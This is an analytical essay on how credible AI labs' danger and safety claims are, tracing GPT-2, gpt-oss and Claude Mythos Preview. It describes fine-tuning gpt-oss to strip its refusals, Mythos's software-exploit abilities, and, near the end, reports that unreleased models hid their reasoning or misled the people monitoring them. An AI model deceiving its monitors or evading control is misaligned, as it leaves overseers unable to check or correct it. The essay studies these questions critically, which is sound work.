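Velez and colleagues studied a danger that was missing from OpenAI's list. In February 2019, OpenAI worried about outsiders who might get hold of a model. By 2025, the company running a model had also become a possible source of trouble, which keeping the weights private does nothing to prevent. In May of that year, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments.

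The evidence on impersonation is less direct. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations use AI to hold two-way text conversations with members of the public, something GPT-2 could not have kept up for long. Their own results suggest that an impersonator faces a trade-off. A 294-word reply that arrives in under a second does not look like it was written by a person. When the researchers slowed the models down and shortened their messages, participants found them more human, but the models no longer outperformed the coached debaters. A program that can match a coached champion in any number of conversations at once is still very useful to a fraudster.

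Hackenburg and colleagues cite studies finding that AI writes a growing share of social media posts, including in political forums. This confirms the part of OpenAI's prediction about quantity. It does not show how many of those posts are abusive or come from fake people, because many users have a chatbot polish their own opinions.

The closest experimental evidence on spam and phishing comes from a test of charitable giving. In their last experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave each participant a £1 bonus and had either a model or a professional fundraiser ask for a donation to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, the model raised the average donation by 21 pence and the fundraisers raised it by 7. The fundraisers came from a firm that had collected more than £800,000 for the same charity. Such a model could presumably also persuade people to give money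 to a bad cause, and the researchers list scams among the dangers. The experiment shows a capability that swindlers could use, but it doesn't show how often they succeed, because giving a bonus to a well-known charity is much easier than handing a password to a stranger.

### From publishing models to renting them out

OpenAI changed how it released its models without waiting for evidence of this kind. In August 2019, it had written that staged release, together with sharing models with partners, was "likely to be a key foundation of responsible publication in AI". Less than ten months later, it had a much stronger model, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, and did not publish the weights at all.

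OpenAI instead offered an API, a service that lets a customer's program send text to OpenAI's computers and receive the model's continuation without getting the weights. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) reported on 11 June that the service would begin as a two-month free trial for invited users, after which OpenAI would charge for it.

OpenAI gave three reasons for choosing an API:

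- Selling access would help to pay for its research, including its work on safety and policy.
- Models of this size were so expensive to run that only large companies could have used the weights, whereas smaller ones could afford the API.
- OpenAI could respond to misuse more easily.

The second reason explains why OpenAI offered a service, but the third is needed to explain why it did not release the weights as well. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI promised to cut off customers who used GPT-3 for harassment, spam, radicalisation or astroturfing, and called the API "inherently safer" than an open release. Nobody can adjust an open release afterwards, and staging the release of GPT-2 had not changed that.

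| | Staged release of weights | API |
|---|---|---|
| What widens over time | The size of the model that everyone can have | The group of people who can use the model |
| Can the company take access back? | No | Yes |
| How the company learns of misuse | From public discussion and reports | Also from what customers send to the service |
| What outsiders can study | Everything in the published models | Only what goes in and what comes out |

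An API is closer to the partnership-based sharing OpenAI tried in 2019 than to its staged release. But with standard terms and a payment system, OpenAI could serve thousands of customers instead of four partners, and still refuse access to any of them.

With GPT-3, OpenAI had both a commercial and a safety reason to withhold a model for the first time. Withholding GPT-2 had brought it no obvious income, and it eventually gave that model away. Because withholding GPT-3 also brought in money, outsiders can no longer tell from the decision alone how much caution influenced it, though OpenAI did list the commercial reason first.

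OpenAI later gave a simpler account of its decision to release the full model. In a submission to a US government agency on open model weights, it wrote that it "did not observe significant misuse effects" during the staged release, and that this gave it the confidence to publish the full model. In November 2019 it had also given other reasons, and had been more open about its limited ability to detect misuse.

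OpenAI could see much more of how people used GPT-3, which they reached through its API. After two years, OpenAI reported that misuse often took "different forms than we feared most", and that real use had taught it things research alone would not have. This is a good argument for releasing models under supervision, and a reason to trust lists of imagined dangers less, including the one from February 2019. But the evidence is in OpenAI's records of what customers asked GPT-3 to write, which nobody outside the company can check, whereas anyone could download GPT-2 and check what Carlini and colleagues had found.

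The change left less for shared publication norms to govern. In its final GPT-2 post, OpenAI said it would continue its work on the subject through a Partnership on AI project called "Responsible Publication Norms for Machine Learning". Such norms suit a laboratory that expects to publish eventually. Once a company makes its money from a model, it has a reason to withhold the weights whether or not they are dangerous, and the pressing questions become who may buy access and what the company does about customers who abuse it. The company can settle those questions in its terms of service without consulting other researchers.

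An API also protects the public only from people who need that company's model. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023), a report that OpenAI co-wrote, deals with propagandists who want to replace paid writers with programs. According to the report, as quoted by The Decoder, even if companies keep the most advanced models behind an API, propagandists "will likely gravitate towards open-source alternatives", and states may build their own. OpenAI had met the same difficulty in August 2019, when two former students put a copy of its model online. By 2023, propagandists who were content with the previous year's quality could choose from many models without having to train one.

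## What makes a claim of danger believable

When a laboratory withholds a model because it is dangerous, outsiders lose the best means of checking whether it is. They have to judge the warning from whatever else the laboratory shows them, and they know that warnings attract attention. In February 2019, OpenAI gave them little evidence to judge by. Two later cases are useful comparisons. In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models and had to persuade people that they were safe enough. In April 2026, its rival Anthropic withheld a model called Claude Mythos Preview because of its ability to break into software.

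### What a bare warning is worth

How far a warning should change a reader's mind depends mainly on how often developers would give the same warning about a harmless model. If $D$ means that a model is dangerous and $W$ that its developer says so, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(D\mid W)=\frac{P(W\mid D)\,P(D)}{P(W\mid D)\,P(D)+P(W\mid \text{not }D)\,P(\text{not }D)}$$

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that 100 of every 1,000 new models are dangerous, so a reader starts out believing that a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. Suppose also that 80% of developers with dangerous models issue a warning, and that 40% of developers with harmless models do too, because they want attention or are honestly mistaken. That makes 80 justified warnings and 360 unjustified ones, so a reader who hears a warning should put the chance of danger at 80 in 440, or about 18%.

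Now suppose independent testers get alarming results from 80% of the dangerous models but only 5% of the harmless ones. Alarming results then come from 80 dangerous models and 45 harmless ones, so a model with an alarming result has a 64% chance of being dangerous.

| What the reader has | Dangerous models (of 100) | Harmless models (of 900) | Chance of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 900 | 10% |
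| A warning | 80 | 360 | 18% |
| Alarming independent test results | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| Both | 64 | 18 | 78% |

The last row assumes that the testers' mistakes are independent of the developer's. Testers who relied on the developer's account would add less.

Even if every developer with a dangerous model warned about it, a warning would raise belief that a model is dangerous to only 22%. Halving the number of unjustified warnings instead would raise that figure to 31%. Unjustified warnings include sincere mistakes, so evidence that OpenAI's staff were really alarmed about GPT-2 removes only some of the doubt.

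A warning is more believable when a false one could hurt whoever gives it. A company that gives up sales by issuing a warning has less reason to invent a danger, and one that publishes details outsiders can check risks being caught in a false claim. In February 2019 OpenAI had no product sales to lose, and it described no misuse experiment that others could repeat.

Even an 18% belief that a model is dangerous can justify a precaution. If a delay costs $C$ and would prevent a loss $L$ from a dangerous model, the delay is worthwhile when $P(D)\times L>C$, where $P(D)$ is the probability that the model is dangerous. At 18%, the loss has to be more than 5.5 times the cost, and at 64% only about 1.6 times. A bare warning may therefore be enough reason for a laboratory to wait a few months, but it is a poor basis for an expensive law.

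### A claim of safety: gpt-oss

Anyone may download and modify OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, which have about 117 billion and 21 billion parameters. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that attackers could fine-tune the models to remove their refusals or make them more harmful, and that OpenAI could not then revoke access.

OpenAI's researchers therefore tried to make the larger model dangerous themselves before releasing it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an adversary who had strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars but could not train such a model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none. They then trained one version for biology, using expert data and a web browser, and another on 264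 puzzles, mostly from hacking competitions.

OpenAI could compare the results with a threshold in its Preparedness Framework, a company policy on severe risks. Under that policy, a model has "High" capability in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The biology version improved substantially, but on all but one of OpenAI's own tests it scored below o3, an earlier closed model that OpenAI had rated below High. It led by a point on the other test. The hacking version barely improved, and in simulated networks none of the models completed an attack without hints.

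OpenAI also assessed the marginal risk of gpt-oss, meaning the risk it would add beyond that of the open-weight models already available. At first, it mainly compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, found the harmful biology version about three to five points better than R1. Two stronger open models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, appeared during the study, and OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss did not significantly advance what open models could do. Competitors' releases had strengthened the case for releasing gpt-oss, much as they had for the full GPT-2. Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of small increases in risk could still reach a dangerous level, so laboratories should consider absolute risk as well.

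The comparison with other open models probably overstated gpt-oss's lead, because the researchers did not fine-tune the other models for harm. The researchers may also have underestimated what a determined attacker could do with gpt-oss, because they used fairly small training sets and simple tools, and did not restore the hazardous biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

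The evaluation group METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang reviewed the method and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers had marked urgent, and disclosed the three urgent ones it had not adopted. OpenAI chose the reviewers and decided what to show them, but readers could at least see where the two sides disagreed.

OpenAI wanted to release these models, so an unsupported assurance of safety would have been as unconvincing as an unsupported warning. But it published the weights, which let anyone repeat the tests. Outsiders will probably discover if a claim of safety about an open-weight model is false, though too late for the developer to take the model back, whereas they may never discover that a claim of danger about a withheld model is false.

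### A claim of danger: Claude Mythos Preview

Former OpenAI employees, including Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, founded Anthropic. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* that its new model had found thousands of serious flaws in software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It expected other developers to have similar models soon and wanted defenders to repair the most important software before then.

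Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million of free use. It did not plan to make the model generally available, but hoped to release others of similar ability once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. It promised a public report within 90 days.

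The evidence came the same day in a technical post, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which described several flaws that programmers had since repaired. One of them, in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Nicholas Carlini had earlier led the study of the text that GPT-2 memorised.

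The researchers also compared the withheld model, Mythos Preview, with Claude Opus 4.6, which was already on sale. They had previously asked Opus 4.6 to write exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) for a set of flaws in the Firefox browser. It produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. OpenAI had not compared its GPT-2 models in this way in February 2019.

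More than 99% of the flaws were still unrepaired, so Anthropic could not describe them without helping attackers. Carlini and colleagues admitted that this made some of their claims hard to verify. As a partial remedy, they published hashes of some of the withheld findings. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a document. Nobody can feasibly reconstruct the document from its hash, but changing a single letter of the document produces a different hash. When Anthropic later publishes a finding, anyone can compute its hash and confirm that the text has not changed, so Anthropic cannot invent findings afterwards. Until then, the hash is not evidence that a flaw is real or serious.

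The best outside evidence came from the AI Security Institute, a British government body. The institute reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a company network, a sequence of 32 steps that would take a person an estimated 20 hours. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. In May, a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and completed a second simulation that no model had finished before, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

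The simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The AI Security Institute therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended system. The institute's results are good evidence that the model had the ability Anthropic described, but weaker evidence of how much damage attackers would do with it.

| | GPT-2, February 2019 | gpt-oss, August 2025 | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 |
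|---|---|---|---|
| Stated threat | Deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale | Attackers fine-tuning the model for biological threats or hacking | Finding and exploiting software flaws |
| Tests shown | Selected samples, no misuse experiment | Deliberately harmful fine-tuning, with results against o3 and other open models | Repaired flaws, exploit counts against an earlier model, hashes of withheld findings |
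| Outside checking | None published | Three outside reviewers, and SecureBio's own tests | UK AI Security Institute, hired security contractors, partners' reports |
| Who got access | Selected reporters to a demonstration version, later four research partners | Anyone | 11 launch partners and over 40 other organisations |
| Condition for release | None | Below "High" even after harmful fine-tuning | Safeguards against the most dangerous outputs, with no stated measure of success |

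Both later cases are well ahead of GPT-2 on tests and outside checking. Anthropic did little better on conditions for release than OpenAI had in 2019, because outsiders could not tell how reliable the safeguards had to be. Access was also uneven. The law firm CMS said in *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* that it was unclear whether the European Commission's AI Office had been able to use the model, even though the Commission enforces the EU's rules on such systems.

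### Whether the flaws needed so strong a model

If people could already do the same things with public models, Anthropic had no good reason to withhold Mythos. Stanislav Fort tested that possibility in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, written for AISLE, a company that sells its own AI security system. He isolated the code relevant to flaws that Anthropic had publicised and gave it to eight small, cheap models. All eight found one of the flaws. The OpenBSD flaw was much harder, and only gpt-oss-120b, which has been available to download since August 2025, explained it fully.

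Fort pointed out that his test skipped the search for the relevant code, which is hard in a program with thousands of files. After a reader challenged him, he also tested a repaired version of the first flaw's code, and most of the models still reported a flaw. Only gpt-oss-120b was right every time. A tool with so many false alarms would overwhelm the people who check its reports.

In *Needles and haystacks*, Semgrep, another security company, reports a harder test. It gave several models the whole file, as Anthropic had done, and none found the flaw. Even when given only the relevant function, none found it reliably. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a penetration tester on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that Fort, in the prompt for the OpenBSD flaw, told the models which operation to look at. It also notes that Bruce Schneier, a prominent security expert who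 had called Mythos marketing hype and cited AISLE's research, apparently advises AISLE.

Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, had better grounds for doubt because he saw what Mythos Preview itself produced. The model reported five flaws in curl, only one of which was genuine, and it was minor. He called the affair "an amazingly successful marketing stunt". But curl is among the most thoroughly checked programs, and several other AI tools had already scanned it. Firefox is much larger. Its developers fixed 423 security flaws in April 2026, and the Forum essay credits Mythos Preview with finding 271 of them.

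In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), distinguishing between finding flaws and exploiting them. It combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well models build exploits, and put Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Some sceptics had argued that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was already public, did about as well. Epoch AI attributes part of this impression to tests of an early version of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners.

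The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Among 21 notable organisations, reports of serious flaws in May were 262% above the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic was giving away up to $100 million of computing at the time, and the extra searching would have turned up more flaws with an older model too. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's main advantages were fewer false alarms and a better sense of which flaws mattered.

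Fort's criticism therefore applies mostly to Anthropic's claim about finding flaws, the part of its case that least depended on a new model. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (May 2026) that Mythos Preview's ability to build complete attacks was a primary reason for restricting it. Fort asked his models to describe an exploit but never had them build one. On a benchmark of 41 flaws cited in the Forum essay, Mythos Preview achieved the most serious kind of attack on 16 to 18, and GPT-5.5 on one or two. Still, Anthropic had drawn much of the attention with the thousands of flaws it reported finding, so the sceptics were responding to a claim the company had made.

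Seven months is also a rough guide to how long such a restriction can last before rivals catch up, though they could well do so sooner. On the day of the announcement, Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was finalising a similar model for a small set of companies.

### How many flaws people repaired

Anthropic restricted the model to give defenders time, so its case also depends on what they did with that time. In April, VulnCheck, a security firm, found only one entry in the public register of software flaws that explicitly credited the project. Openwall (2026), which hosts a mailing list on software security, reproduced Anthropic's figures for 22 May, which showed 1,596 flaws reported to the software's maintainers and 97 repaired. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 and counted 629 repairs. The share repaired had risen from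 6% to 12%, but about 30,000 more possible flaws had yet to be checked or reported.

Patrick Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), written for VulnCheck, examined Anthropic's records when the project was nearly five months old. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 repairs, but its detailed ledger listed only 202. Delay may explain part of the difference, because Anthropic had updated the ledger only twice. Anthropic's lists of public advisories also did not match the ledger.

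His figures on severity are more damaging. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers called 51.3% that. In April, Anthropic had reported that its contractors agreed exactly with Claude's rating in 89% of 198 cases, and had used this to estimate how many serious flaws it had found. The contractors worked for Anthropic. The maintainers know how people use their software, but some may be reluctant to call their own mistakes critical. If the maintainers' ratings hold generally, there are a little over half as many serious flaws as Claude's ratings implied.

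Most of the findings appear to be real. Outside security firms reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 94% valid. Anthropic warns that this figure includes flaws that had already been reported or that maintainers are unlikely to fix. It also leaves out 3,225 findings that Anthropic sent directly to maintainers without an outside check.

The repair count is a poor test of whether the model was dangerous, since attackers can still use an unrepaired flaw. It is better evidence of how useful the delay was. Anthropic named human review as the main bottleneck, and a stronger model worsens that bottleneck by finding flaws faster than people can confirm them. The count also seems to leave out much of the partners' own work, since the Firefox developers alone made more repairs in April than Anthropic's dashboard showed for all projects in late May.

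### Release two months later

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released the next version of the model to selected partners as Claude Mythos 5 and to the public, with safeguards, as Claude Fable 5. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus treated this as proof of a trick. He wrote that Anthropic had called the model too dangerous to release, watched its valuation rise, "tacked some guardrails on" and started selling it. He traced the method to GPT-2, pointing out that several people who wrote OpenAI's 2019 post now worked at Anthropic, and summed it up as "scare, hype" and eventual release.

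Anthropic answers that it had announced this plan in April, when it made wider release depend on safeguards. According to *Behold Mythos!*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, these safeguards are separate programs that examine each request to Fable 5. If a request concerns cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, among other subjects, the model refuses it or passes it to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. As long as this works, people who pay for Fable 5 do not get the hacking ability that Anthropic withheld. Anthropic warned that the safeguards were imperfect.

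Marcus also observed that the world had not ended. This is weak evidence against the warning, because only selected organisations had the model during those two months. It is also weak evidence that withholding the model prevented any harm.

His suspicion of the motive is harder to dismiss. Anthropic decided by itself that the safeguards were good enough, without having stated a standard beforehand, and went ahead when few of the reported flaws had been fixed. One of Fable 5's original restrictions secretly weakened its answers to people building advanced AI, some of whom presumably worked for competitors. After an outcry, Anthropic made that restriction visible but kept it. When a safety measure also hinders competitors, outsiders cannot tell from the measure alone why it was adopted.

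The financial incentive was much larger than OpenAI's in February 2019. By September, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public while assuring governments that their models were not unacceptably risky. That month, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability, and that only trusted testers would initially have access to the strongest of those abilities. As with OpenAI in 2019, the motive is little help in judging whether the warning is true.

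### Whether GPT-2 made later warnings less believed

Several commentators, including Marcus, have connected the two cases. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* recalls that the industry "rolled its eyes" in 2019, but argues that Anthropic had real evidence. It quotes the programmer Simon Willison, who wrote that calling a model too dangerous to release is "a great way to build buzz" but expected that the caution was warranted this time. These are the opinions of individuals who follow AI closely, and none of them measured whether GPT-2 had changed what other people believe.

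Suppose a reader concludes from GPT-2 that 70% of developers with harmless models would issue a warning, rather than the 40% in the earlier calculation. The reader's belief that a model is dangerous then falls from 18% to 11% after a bare warning, but stays at 64% after alarming independent tests. A remembered false alarm should therefore most weaken warnings that come without evidence. Willison and The Decoder are consistent with this, as both remembered GPT-2 and still took Anthropic seriously.

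Marcus complained that people had panicked over Mythos, which is evidence against the idea that GPT-2 made the public much more skeptical of later warnings. Many of the doubters also had reasons unrelated to GPT-2, such as Stenberg's results with curl. Researchers could isolate GPT-2's effect by showing two groups the same new warning, reminding only one group about GPT-2, and comparing how many people in each believed the warning.

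In the 2024 essay that Willison quotes at length, Clark compared OpenAI to a trader with bad timing and conceded "a poor record" of judging the scale and severity of AI's harms as well as their timing. This is a large concession, because nobody can refute a forecast of danger that has no date, and a laboratory deciding whether to publish needs to know whether the danger is present now. The tests of Mythos Preview largely settled timing, since the flaws existed and the model could already exploit some of them, but left scale and severity open.

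Clark also urged governments to be very cautious about using imagined future risks to justify present action. He called policy "a ratchet", because governments rarely give back a power once they have it. He still supported the recommendation in OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement that governments monitor the spread and abilities of AI systems. Monitoring is less burdensome than restriction, so a much weaker belief in the danger is enough to justify it. It would also give governments their own test results to compare with a company's warning.

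### Warnings about models that outsiders cannot test

In November 2026, warnings came from employees rather than from a company announcement. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe to release* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios, cited more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. The sources said that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. They also said that the models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that some had hidden their reasoning or misled the people monitoring them about it. Some insiders thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

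Employees who speak to a reporter risk their jobs and gain no publicity, so their warning deserves more weight than a press release. But the number of sources can mislead. If 24 people's warnings were independent and each doubled the odds of danger, together they would multiply the odds by $2^{24}$, or nearly 17 million. Employees of two companies who have seen the same tests or heard the same arguments are far from independent, and two dozen of them may add little to what two or three could have told the reporter.

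Mills's article contains no test results that an outsider could examine. Mathematicians can read the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that an Anthropic researcher produced with an unreleased version of Claude, which is some evidence of the models' power. But the employees feared that people could not control such a model, and the proof doesn't show whether they can.

A company may also leave a model unreleased without being afraid of it. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (August 2026) reported that Anthropic was making heavy internal use of an unreleased model somewhat better than Mythos 5. The company described it as one of many exploratory versions that it never intended to release.

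In response to Mills, OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, but that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." In 2019, OpenAI could prevent strangers from misusing the full GPT-2 by keeping it on its own computers. A model that deceives its testers can do harm on its developer's computers too, so outside testers would have to examine it there before anyone decides whether to release it.
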